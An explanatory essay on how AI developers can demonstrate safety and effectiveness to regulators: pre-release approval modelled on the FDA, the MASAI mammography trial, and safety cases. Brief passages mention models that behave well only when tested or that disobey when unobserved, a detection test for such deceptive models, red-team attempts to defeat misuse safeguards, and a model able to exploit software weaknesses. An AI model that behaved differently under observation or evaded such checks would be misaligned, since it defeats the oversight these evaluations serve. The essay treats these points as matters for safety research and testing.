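# Demonstrating to regulators that deployed AI is safe and effective

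## What it means to demonstrate that an automated system is safe and effective

The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* is a white paper on how companies and public bodies in the United States should design and use automated systems. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, published it in October 2022 after a year of public consultation. It defines an automated system broadly, as any software or process that uses computation to make decisions or help people make them, so both a simple scoring formula and a chatbot count. The Blueprint applies to systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, their opportunities, or their access to things like health care and credit. The first of its five principles is that people should be protected from "unsafe or ineffective systems".

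The Office attached three demands to that principle. Developers should build in safeguards that protect the public "in a proactive and ongoing manner". They should avoid data that is unsuitable for the task or that carries old errors into new decisions. They should also "demonstrate the safety and effectiveness of the system".

The White House text puts much of what an engineer would call demonstration under the heading of protection from harm, including testing before release, in conditions as close as possible to real use, and monitoring for as long as the system runs. Its heading on demonstration covers only independent evaluation and reporting, both of which let other people check the system. Under this heading, developers should give outsiders such as researchers, journalists, inspectors general and auditors genuine access to the finished system, and should not be able to withdraw that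 access without good reason. They should also publish regular plain-language reports on how the system performs, with error rates for each demographic group, comparisons with earlier systems and the results of monitoring.

The Office gave developers little detail on how to comply. It named the performance of people already doing the job as the baseline that a system should meet before and after release, but it set no error rate, margin or level of confidence. It asked for realistic tests without specifying the type or size of study. It listed possible evaluators but gave none of them the power to decide whether the evidence was good enough. Some of these omissions were deliberate, since the Office expected others to write technical standards for each sector. The document is also non-binding. Under the legal disclaimer at the front, it is not US government policy and gives nobody a right to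 enforce in court.

The Blueprint had little traceable effect. *Who Followed the Blueprint?* (Lage, Pruitt and Arnold, 2024) reviewed the public records of 15 federal departments a year after the Blueprint was published and found that five had mentioned it by name. Twelve had done work in line with at least one of its principles, but much of that work had begun earlier or responded to executive orders, which departments must obey. The review relied on public documents, so it could have missed influence that those documents didn't record.

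On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden administration's main executive order on AI, according to the law firm Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025). The Blueprint was a separate document, but The Conference Board, a business research group, judged that it was likely "no longer operative" either. Its text is still on an archived White House website, under a notice that it is historical material.

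Some of its substance remains in rules for the government's own AI. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo to federal agencies, requires an agency to test high-impact AI before using it, monitor it afterwards and stop using it if it does not comply. But the required independent reviewer works inside the same agency, and the agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements in writing. The Department of Homeland Security has since loosened its own rules. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reported that the department's chief AI officer may now waive any requirement in its AI directive, including bans on particular uses, as long as the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy.

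Federal requirements for private developers are weaker. In August 2026 the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, but did not release it publicly, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The next month AI executives signed a safety accord with the president, while Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). So the Blueprint's demand has little force. Whether a developer could meet it depends on what "demonstrate" means.

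### Demonstration and assurance

Suppose a benefits agency receives 10,000 applications a month and has enough staff to check 1,000 of them for fraud. A company offers software that ranks every application from most to least suspicious. Before the agency buys it, the agency and the company write down a claim that, over three months, staff will find at least twice as much fraud among the top-ranked applications as among the same number picked at random. Each month staff check 500 applications from each group, without knowing which is which, so that they do not look harder at the ones the software flagged. After three months they have found 180 frauds in the 1,500 top-ranked applications and 60 in the 1,500 random ones. That is three times as many, with a 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance, of about 2.3 to 4.0. The claim holds because the whole interval is above two.

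This is a demonstration, meaning a test or study that shows that a claim fixed in advance is true, and that could have shown it was false. If staff had found 90 frauds in the top-ranked pile, the company would have failed the test. Fixing the claim in advance matters because a company that chose it afterwards could report whichever month or type of fraud made the product look best.

The invented figures are close to real ones. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses machine learning to flag risky requests for advances, which are early payments of the benefit Universal Credit. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the model was about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk in 2024/25 as a randomised control group. Human decision makers judged the cases in both groups, and the comparison could have shown no advantage for the model.

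The agency in the example wants to use the software for years, but the trial lasted only three months. According to ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), an international standard on vocabulary, a full claim covers a property, the limits on its value, the uncertainty allowed, how long the claim applies and under what conditions. The trial measured fraud found per check at one agency over one quarter. A claim that covers five years is a different claim, which nobody has tested.

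The agency needs assurance to cross that gap. The same standard defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved", so it differs from a test result mainly in covering future performance. The agency might reason that applicants cannot see their scores, that the contract forbids the company to change the software without notice, and that the most common frauds have barely changed in a decade. These are reasons, separate from any test of the software, to expect the test result to hold for cases the test did not include.

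A demonstration that a system is safe can exist without good grounds to believe that the system in use is safe, and vice versa. If a company replaces a tool's model the week after the trial, the demonstration still stands, but it applies to software that no one uses any more. If a tool has no connection to an agency's payment system and only staff can stop a payment, the agency has good grounds to believe, before any trial, that the tool will not cut off anyone's money by itself.

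An automated system can fail in use even after years of careful work have given officials reasons to trust it, as Amsterdam found with Smart Check, a tool for picking out welfare applications that needed investigation. According to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that followed the project, the city hired consultants, spoke to academic experts, audited the system extensively for bias and brought in welfare recipients to comment on the design. The city found bias in testing and revised the system. It also undertook, in its public register of algorithms, to decide after a pilot whether the new way of working was better for residents. Some biases remained in the live pilot, including one against women, and the city scrapped the tool, according to a project summary from the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The pilot, which used real applications, showed that officials were wrong to believe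 that a correction made in testing would hold in use.

### Safety, effectiveness and safeguards

The invented trial measured effectiveness, which is whether a system does its job. It did little to measure safety, which is whether the system harms people in the process. Of the 1,500 people whose applications the software ranked highest, 1,320 were honest. Random selection would have picked 1,440 honest people, so the comparison seems to favour the software. But suppose half of the 1,320 belong to a minority that makes up a fifth of all honest applicants. The company would still have passed its test, even though honest members of that minority were four times as likely as other honest applicants to be ranked in the top 1,500 and face whatever delay and suspicion follow.

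Something similar may be true of the British model. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* reports that internal documents show "consistent, statistically significant bias" in the tool, which scores almost a million applications a year. That does not contradict the department's figure, because a model can find three times as much fraud as random selection would and still spread its mistakes unfairly. Conversely, software that ordered applications at random would single out no group but would be useless for finding fraud.

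US medical device law requires reasonable assurance of both safety and effectiveness. In medicine the two are hard to separate, because a product that does not work can hurt the people who rely on it. The Blueprint gives the example of a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that performed worse than its designer claimed and wore out staff with false alarms.

Safeguards need to be assessed separately, because it is much easier to show that one exists than that it works. DWP's *UC Advances model fairness assessment July 2025* (2025) describes the "ultimate safeguard" as an employee who reviews each high-risk request and makes the decision, but this doesn't establish how often the employee notices that the model is wrong. The invented agency could measure this by slipping 100 applications it already knows to be honest into the high-risk pile and counting how many its staff clear. Clearing 97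 would show that the human check works, while clearing only 60 would mean that staff had wrongly accused 40 people.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy says that monitoring should test how accurate a system's predictions are, and not rely only on its human operator's opinion of them. In the same document, the office describes how stalkers tracked people with a device made for finding lost items. The manufacturer responded with phone alerts for anyone who seemed to be tracked this way, but some phones could not receive them.

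### Evidence before and after release

The tracker also shows that a product can cause harm while working exactly as designed. Some harms are present from the first day, such as a bias that the fraud software picked up from past investigations. Others develop over time. Fraudsters change their methods, or a recession brings in applicants unlike those in the trial, and the software gets worse even though nobody has changed it. Engineers call this drift. The company may issue an update that behaves differently from the version staff tested. A pensions office may borrow the tool for applications unlike any it has processed. In Wilkinson's report, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology raised that worry about Homeland Security's plans to share its AI code, since one part of the department could adopt a model that another part had built and reviewed for a different mission. People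 may also misuse the software, as when a hurried caseworker treats a high score as proof of guilt.

A system can also distort the evidence used to judge it. The White House text describes a policing algorithm that kept sending officers to neighbourhoods they already visited regularly, even when crime was higher elsewhere, because it reused data from previous arrests and its own earlier predictions. The fraud software could have the same fault. If staff check only the applications it flags, they find only the kinds of fraud it can already detect, and each round of retraining narrows that range further.

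For these reasons, the date of the evidence matters as well as its quality. Premarket evidence, such as the three-month trial, comes from before release, and postmarket evidence comes from a product in use. For example, the agency could keep checking 100 random applications a month after buying the software, which would give it a slow but steady measure of what the software misses. Only postmarket evidence can cover updates that the company writes after release, but some people may already have been harmed by the time it arrives.

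The party with the burden of proof must supply the evidence and loses if it falls short. Suppose the agency studies its software for bias and the result is inconclusive. The same result would keep the tool out of use if the agency had to show that it is fair, but would allow its use if applicants had to show that it is unfair. The Office of Science and Technology Policy put the burden on those who build and use automated systems, and included not deploying a system among the possible outcomes of testing, but there was no judge to rule that a developer had failed to meet that burden.

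In practice, the burden of proof often falls on outsiders, who may not get to see the evidence. Big Brother Watch says that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) went to court to keep details of its model's data risks secret. The IMA (2026), a British watchdog for the rights of EU citizens, asked the department for assurance that it had effective safeguards against bias in the same model. The department agreed to discuss classified information in a meeting, so the watchdog could not publish the details. The watchdog may have heard good reasons for confidence, but people whose payments are on hold cannot check those reasons themselves.

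People who accept these distinctions still disagree about what society should ask of developers. Some want a developer to prove to a regulator that a system is safe before anyone can use it. Others think a safety case, a structured written argument backed by many kinds of evidence, can justify release if critical reviewers have looked for flaws in it. Still others would let developers show what they can before release and gather the rest of the evidence from real use, as long as the system can be withdrawn if the results are bad. And some researchers doubt that anyone can demonstrate the safety of a general-purpose system in advance, because people will use it in ways that no one thought to test.

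## The view that developers should prove safety to a regulator before release

People who want proof of safety before release usually have drug regulation in mind. A US company cannot sell a new drug until the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the company's evidence and approved the drug. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes treating frontier models in a similar way. It uses the term approval regulation for any scheme that puts the burden of proof on the developer, so that a firm cannot market a product until a regulator has accepted experiments that demonstrate its safety.

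Congress adopted this approach for drugs after a mass poisoning. In 1937 the drug company S.E. Massengill sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide, mainly for children with strep throat. Its laboratory had checked the product's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested whether it was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, an ingredient of antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The system later worked as intended with thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to approve it, and *Certified Safe* reports 17 affected births in the United States, compared with thousands in countries that had allowed the drug. *Automating FDA Regulation* (2022) recounts that in 1962 Congress also empowered the FDA to demand proof that a drug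 works.

The argument for extending this to AI is that the developer built the system, has the test results, and can run more tests. But it also makes money from sales, so it has a reason not to look very hard for problems unless someone requires it to. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The institute, which studies the power of technology companies, thinks the same may be true of AI. It doubts that fines would have this effect, because large technology firms often budget for them.

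The other argument, made in AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do*, is that enforcement after release often comes too late to repair the harm. Someone rejected by a faulty hiring tool two years ago has since taken another job or gone without one, and a fine paid to the government does nothing for them.

### The US standard for medical devices

Medical device law already governs some AI, including software that reads scans or predicts illness. The main rule on evidence is 21 CFR 860.7, which the FDA applies when deciding whether to approve the riskiest devices. Most AI devices take an easier route, in which the FDA clears them because they are similar to an earlier device.

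Under this rule the FDA judges a device for a particular use. It considers who the device is for, the conditions of use, the likely benefits and injuries, and how reliable the device is. A manufacturer may submit any evidence, but the agency relies only on "valid scientific evidence". This can come from controlled trials, partly controlled studies, trials without a matched comparison group, well-documented case histories by qualified experts, or reports of significant experience with a device already on sale. In each case, qualified experts must be able to conclude fairly and responsibly from the evidence that there is reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Isolated case reports and unsupported opinions do not qualify, but the FDA may use them to identify a device whose safety is questionable.

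A device counts as safe only if its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as intended and with adequate instructions and warnings. The evidence must also show that there is no "unreasonable risk of illness or injury". Suppose software that looks for strokes on brain scans gets 30 patients in every 1,000 to treatment sooner and sends five others for a procedure they did not need. The FDA could find it safe even though it harms some people. It could not find a device safe if the device had no benefit and carried any risk.

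A device is effective if it will give "clinically significant results" in "a significant portion of the target population". A clinically significant result must matter to patients, not just be statistically detectable. The regulation sets no percentage for the portion of patients who must benefit. The evidence must come mainly from well-controlled investigations, unless the FDA decides that other valid evidence is enough. These investigations need a clear objective, a way of choosing and grouping subjects that limits bias, and a control group. The control group may receive no treatment, a placebo or an established treatment, or it may consist of past patients. The tested device must be standardised in its design and performance, which is harder for software that its maker updates every few months.

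Both tests require "reasonable assurance", which is less than proof. The manufacturer has to supply the evidence, and the FDA decides whether it is adequate as a whole. Even when the evidence includes a successful trial, the agency has to judge whether the result will hold for other hospitals and patients, and how much risk the benefit justifies.

The rules for drugs are stricter than those for devices about what kind of evidence counts. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works, which it defines as adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, by qualified experts. The FDA has traditionally taken this to mean at least two trials, although since 1997 the law has allowed it to accept one trial with confirming evidence. Case histories or experience with a marketed product can sometimes replace a trial for a device, but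 not for a drug. People who call for an "FDA for AI" often compare models with drugs, but the FDA regulates medical AI under the looser device rules.

### What a full demonstration looks like

Researchers in Sweden have tested an AI product very rigorously. European breast screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. In the MASAI trial, researchers at four sites randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram for risk and highlighted anything suspicious. One radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones.

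The researchers' main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. A screening method that misses more cancers would raise this rate. They decided in advance that AI support would pass if the rate was no more than 20% higher than with standard reading. This kind of study, called a non-inferiority trial, tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. That is a sensible test for a tool partly meant to save radiologists' time.

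*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results. The table combines its figures with the raw counts in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | With AI support | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
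| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI support passed because the top of that range is just below the limit of 1.20. An earlier analysis of the trial had found that AI support cut the work of reading scans by 44%.

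The press text that ecancer carried went further and described AI as reducing later cancer diagnoses by 12%. The trial did not establish that reduction, because its result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* described the drop as non-significant. The rise in the share of cancers found at screening was statistically significant.

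It is less clear how much the extra detection helped the women. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared afterwards. Chance may explain part of the gap. Some of the other 65 cancers would probably have been diagnosed in later years, and finding them early may have helped. Others might never have made anyone ill, in which case the women had treatment they did not need. The European panel thought a real benefit more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Following the same women through later rounds of screening would give a firmer answer.

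The trial also covered only one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine. The radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. The researchers did not record the women's race or ethnicity, so they could not check whether the software worked equally well across racial and ethnic groups.

The software has changed too since MASAI, which used version 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a retrospective study, found that version 2.1 gave the top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. In MASAI, the top score determined which scans got a second reader, so a clinic that installs the new version and keeps the same rule is using a procedure that the trial did not test, even though the new version looks like an improvement.

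No regulator made this trial a condition of sale. The software already had US clearance and a European safety mark when the final results came out, and a cancer charity and Swedish public bodies paid for the research. Supporters of pre-release approval can fairly argue that the best evidence on the product exists because others chose to gather it. But the trial took almost five years from enrolling the first woman to the final result, and requiring it before sale would have kept the product off the market for a long time.

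### Extending the idea to AI in general

The MASAI trial was possible because the software did one task and its most serious failure, a missed cancer, was common enough to count. Frontier models are used for many purposes, and some of the harms that most worry governments, such as help with making a biological weapon, are too serious to measure by waiting for them to happen.

Wasil and colleagues (2024) tried to adapt the duty of proof to such systems in *Affirmative safety*. They propose that a regulator list the main dangers and set a maximum acceptable probability for each. A developer would then have to show that its activities keep each risk below its limit. A lack of evidence of danger would not be enough. Their illustrative limits include 1 in 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. They base the approach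 on nuclear power, where reactor designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

A developer could offer behavioural evidence, which comes from a model's outputs, including its responses to people trying to make it misbehave. Because a model might behave well only when it detects a test, Wasil and colleagues also want evidence about its internal workings. In one test they propose, a developer would receive a set of models that behave identically, some of them trained to disobey when nobody is watching, and would have to pick out the deceptive ones. They would also accept evidence from how the developer trained the model, ideally a mathematical guarantee. The regulator would also examine the company's security against theft, its safety culture and its emergency plans.

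This is much more demanding than the risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US standards agency, which is voluntary and sets no acceptable level of risk. It is also much harder to satisfy, because reactor engineers can estimate risk from the known failure rates of pumps and valves, and AI developers have no equivalent. The illustrative limits do not specify a period, although a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster per year is about ten times as high a risk as the same chance per decade. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that research on models' internal workings had not yet produced a finding that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

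Three campaigning and research groups, Accountable Tech, AI Now and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), want the duty to prove safety to cover much more than frontier models. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), by NTIA, a telecommunications agency in the US Department of Commerce, quotes their demand that "companies should have to prove their AI offerings are not harmful". Taken literally, this is stricter than the law on medicines, since almost every effective drug harms somebody, and critics say such a duty would amount to a ban. A standard like the FDA's, which weighs benefits against risks, would be easier to defend. NTIA agreed that developers should be responsible for proving their claims but thought it impractical to require certification of every AI system.

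Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined how well approval suits frontier models in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They see some advantages, according to the passages that *Certified Safe* quotes. A regulator is likely to set a higher bar for release than a company would set itself, so the company does more testing. Drug companies also have good reason to behave well with the FDA, because they make most of their profit from new products and will need its approval again. *Certified Safe* argues that the same applies to AI developers, because newer models overtake each frontier model within about a year.

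Carpenter and Ezell think the evidence available on frontier AI is poorly suited to an approval process. Approval works when there are "large samples and well-defined risks", and frontier AI offers neither. A drug trial can compare thousands of patients with thousands of others, but there is no similar group of past AI disasters for estimating the chance of another. They also warn that regulators may set standards by assuming that future harms will resemble past ones.

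*Certified Safe* proposes a process based on the one used in aviation. A developer planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would need permission before it started. During training, it would agree with the regulator on a list of requirements for release and an experiment to test each one. It could release the model only if the regulator confirmed that the model met every requirement.

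Choosing the safety requirements may be the hardest part. US aircraft rules require a way for a flight attendant to enter the cockpit if the pilots collapse. Someone had to think of that failure before writing the rule, and aviation regulators have had decades of accidents to learn from. *Certified Safe* rates both choosing requirements and showing that a model meets them as "deep" challenges, its most serious category. Approval before release therefore seems better suited to a scan reader or a fraud detector, whose errors people can count, than to frontier models, the focus of most current calls for it.

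### Cost, delay and advantage to large firms

Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argues that the cost of complying before release falls hardest on startups. In Lyons's view, Anthropic and OpenAI can afford it, but it may keep a new company out of the market. Lyons, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, was not surprised that OpenAI's chief executive had asked the Senate for a licensing scheme. Engine, a startup advocacy group, made a similar complaint to NTIA, warning of a "regulatory moat" around established companies.

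*Certified Safe* replies that approval would apply only to the largest models. Companies were already spending more than $100 million to train one in 2024, so the cost of approval would hardly be what kept a competitor out. The government could also subsidise new entrants, perhaps from fees on the industry. Industry fees already supply about half of the FDA's budget for medical product safety.

That reply holds only while dangerous models are expensive to train. *Certified Safe* itself cites a forecast that the cost of training a model with the capabilities its threshold implied in 2024 would fall from over $150 million to $1 million by 2028. A regulator would then have to put many small companies through the process or let some dangerous models be released without it.

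Small companies that make hiring or medical tools need a different answer, because their products may do serious harm without using much computing power. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) describes how the FDA requires more testing for products that are riskier or more novel. The AI Now Institute thinks that similar flexibility would weaken the complaint that approval is too expensive. This flexibility would help the maker of a simple scheduling tool, but a startup with a risky product would still face large costs before its first sale.

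Delay can also lead to deaths. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that any safety evaluation must count the benefits that people miss while they wait, such as faster diagnosis. The device standard weighs the benefits and risks of using a device, but does not count the harm to patients who go without it during the review. In MASAI, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. At those rates, a programme that screens a million women a year would find 1,400 more cancers at screening for each year that it used the software, though some might never have caused illness.

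Supporters of approval answer that reviews can get faster. The FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, according to *Certified Safe*, and most experiments on AI models take far less time than a clinical trial. But MASAI was slow because the researchers had to recruit more than 100,000 women and then wait two years for cancers to appear, and no regulator could have shortened that wait. Still, nobody knew in 2021 that the software would do well. The sepsis tool in the Blueprint had also looked promising to its designer, and delaying its release would have spared hospitals its false alarms.

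Lyons also warns that a certificate could create a false sense of security. If developers with full access to their own models cannot predict when those models will make things up, a government programme is unlikely to do better. He would instead rely on companies' concern for their reputations and on lawsuits after harm occurs. His example is Anthropic, which decided in April 2026 not to release its Mythos model to the public after its own tests showed that the model could find and exploit software weaknesses. But if developers cannot predict how their models will fail, their private tests deserve no more trust than a regulator's. Anthropic's decision also does not bind its competitors. And lawsuits may not deter the worst harms because, as *Certified Safe* points out, negligence would be hard to prove and the damages could exceed everything the company owned.

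Mythos led the White House to consider requiring approval before release. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, spoke of releasing models once "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The technology industry and other parts of the White House pushed back (CSIS, *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule*). The order President Trump signed in June gave the government up to 30 days to review a frontier model before release, but only if the developer agreed (Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*).

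Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that the government should be able to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would grant a similar power, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), but they had not published a text. A company could challenge the government's decision in federal court.

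*Certified Safe* argues that a regulator with the power to recall products is an approval regulator "in all but name". But the burden of proof can still differ. If tests of a new model were inconclusive, an approval regulator would keep it off the market, while a government that had to find a model unsafe before blocking it would have to allow its release.

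## The view that a reviewed argument can justify confidence

A developer can pass every test a regulator sets and still not know whether the results will hold in public use. Supporters of safety cases want the developer to argue in writing that they will, and want critical reviewers to look for mistakes in the argument before release. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) write in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that the developer typically prepares a safety case before a major decision, such as whether to release a model. An independent party then reviews it, and a company board or a regulator decides whether to go ahead.

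The method comes from industries where one accident can kill many people. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) describes how it developed in response to disasters such as the 1957 fire at the Windscale nuclear reactor in England and the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform. Regulators in these industries had traditionally checked whether a company followed set design rules. According to Buhl and colleagues, critics came to think this gave companies little reason to examine the safety of the whole system.

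### How a safety case is built

The writer starts with a top-level claim and splits it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims, and without it a reviewer would have only test results.

Hawkins gives the example of an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use". The writer has to specify which pump, what counts as routine use, and how safe is adequately safe. The pump's hazard log lists three dangers: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. For each danger, the writer makes a sub-claim that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. Each sub-claim needs its own evidence, and the argument assumes that the hazard log is complete.

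Engineers call anything that would undermine the argument a defeater. Suppose the writer claims that a valve cannot stick and cites a laboratory test. A record of the valve sticking in a hospital would contradict the claim. If the laboratory had tested a different valve, the claim might still be true, but the test would not support it.

### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to show that its chatbot's self-harm protections work. Its top claim is that, over the next six months, the chatbot will fail seriously in fewer than 1 in 1,000 English-language conversations in which an adult shows signs of suicidal thinking. A serious failure is a reply that encourages self-harm, helps with it, or ignores a clear statement of intent. The company runs 10,000 test conversations and finds three serious failures. Allowing for chance, the true rate in conversations like these is probably below 0.9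 in 1,000.

This result is a demonstration, but it covers only the test conversations. The company needs all five sub-claims below to reach the top claim. The figures are invented.

| Sub-claim | Support | Basis | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot fails seriously in fewer than 1 in 1,000 test conversations | 3 failures in 10,000 | Measurement | Testers reworded prompts that had caused failures |
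| The graders recognise serious failures | They caught 97 of 100 planted examples | Measurement | Real failures are subtler than the planted ones |
| The definition of a serious failure covers the replies most likely to do grave harm | Five clinicians agreed on it | Judgement | A user comes to harm after replies that the definition allows |
| The test conversations resemble real ones | The company compared their topics and wording with a sample of real conversations | Part measurement, part judgement | Real conversations differ in a way that nobody compared |
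| The chatbot will keep behaving as it did in the tests | The company retests it before every update | Judgement | Users find a new way round the protections |

Suppose a reviewer notices that every test conversation was under 20 messages long, while 5% of real conversations run to hundreds. If the chatbot fails seriously in 2% of those long conversations, its overall failure rate is about 1.3 in 1,000. The top claim is then false, even though the company counted its test results correctly. The company could test long conversations and fix what it finds, or limit conversation length and narrow the claim to match. In both cases the written argument has helped, because the reviewer could see from it that the company was relying on the test conversations being similar to real ones.

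Some safeguards also have to withstand people trying to defeat them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how a developer might estimate the effect of such safeguards. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and members of a red team try to get the AI assistant to fulfil them. The developer plots how many requests each person gets through against the time spent trying, then adjusts the curves for measures it has assessed separately, such as account bans, and extends them into a smooth trend. The times and successes are measured, but the adjustment and extension depend on judgement, as does the final step of estimating how much harm people will do from how hard misuse is. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that red teaming can measure this difficulty but that relating it to overall risk needs more research.

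### Why supporters prefer an argument to fixed rules

Buhl and colleagues put the burden of proof on the developer, as supporters of pre-release approval do, but they would let the developer choose how to make its case. Developers usually know more about their models than regulators do, and a rule that requires particular tests may be out of date by the time the next model is released.

They also think writing out the argument improves the assessment, because it exposes assumptions the developer had not noticed. If a safeguard later stops working, staff can trace which claims depended on it. The developer should therefore keep the document up to date and compare its estimates with what happens after release. For instance, if the chatbot company found eight serious failures in its first 1,000 relevant conversations, it would have to revise its case.

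Buhl and colleagues accept that this flexibility has drawbacks. Outsiders can read a rule and see whether a company broke it, but a safety case may be long, technical and partly secret. Reviewers have to use their own judgement, so they may pass a weak case or favour a company they know well. On balance, Buhl and colleagues prefer safety cases for frontier AI, where a few rich companies build systems that change quickly. That reasoning applies less well to the fraud software, because a regulator could simply require its maker to count the software's errors.

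The arguments a developer can make also depend on what its system can do. Buhl and colleagues adopt four types of argument from Clymer and colleagues (2024). A developer can argue that its system is unable to cause serious harm, that controls would stop it, that it can be trusted not to cause harm, or that other AI systems have verified its safety. In 2024 most methods supported the first type. Anthropic's tests of Mythos have since shown that a developer can lose that option. The model found and exploited software weaknesses, so nobody can argue that it is unable to help with cyberattacks.

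AI also raises problems for the method that pumps and reactors do not. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Evaluators often have no agreed right answer to compare its output with. And when a hospital or government office builds a tool on another company's model, that company may update the model after the review.

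### The Validity Case

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes that an institution write a Validity Case, which sets out the evidence for each claim about a person that the institution relies on when deciding how to treat them. People should not have to disprove unsupported claims about their own character.

The main example is an employer that wants to reject job applicants automatically, using a model that predicts who will still be in the job after a year. The model has predicted well for people the employer hired in the past. Managers describe a low score as evidence of poor diligence. The employer is therefore claiming that a low-scoring applicant is likely to leave, that the applicant lacks diligence, and that rejecting low scorers will improve recruitment. The model's record of accuracy supports only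 the first claim, and only for people like those the employer has already hired.

Mukundan and colleagues would have an assessor examine three kinds of validity.

Construct validity concerns whether an output measures what the institution says it measures. A retention score does not measure diligence, because how long people stay in a job depends partly on working conditions and on what other jobs are available. Even retention needs a careful definition, because the records may mix resignations and dismissals.

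Internal validity concerns whether the evidence supports the relationship the institution asserts, within the group it studied. Suppose that working night shifts makes people leave ten months sooner, and that managers gave night shifts to 60% of staff without degrees but 20% of those with degrees. A model with no data on shifts would estimate that graduates stay four months longer, even if a degree made no difference. The error is the ten-month effect of night shifts multiplied by the 40-point gap between the two groups. The model could still forecast accurately as long as managers kept assigning shifts in the same way. But its forecasts would not show that people without degrees are less diligent. More records of the same kind would not show this either, because greater diligence and better shifts could both explain them.

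External validity concerns whether the evidence applies to the people and conditions the institution will use the system for. The employer knows how long its past recruits stayed but has no such record for people it turned away, and the new policy would apply to every applicant.

An assessor could then reach one of four findings:

- If a claim has no defensible meaning, the institution must reword or withdraw it.
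- If the claim makes sense but the evidence is too weak, the institution must gather more, narrow the use, or stop relying on the claim.
- If the evidence supports a limited use, the assessor permits only that use and requires monitoring.
- If the evidence contradicts the claim, the institution must suspend its use and reconsider past decisions.

Under this scheme the employer would have to stop describing low scorers as lacking diligence, including in the reasons it gives to applicants. It could not reject people automatically until it had evidence about the whole range of applicants and about the effects of the policy. It could get some of that evidence by comparing the model with a validated test of the job's tasks.

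The proposal addresses a problem that accuracy tests miss, which is that managers can misread a model's accurate predictions. But it sets no universal accuracy threshold, so two assessors could read the same file and reach different findings. Mukundan and colleagues want researchers to study whether that happens, and whether the proposal leads to better decisions than existing checks.

### Alignment plausibility

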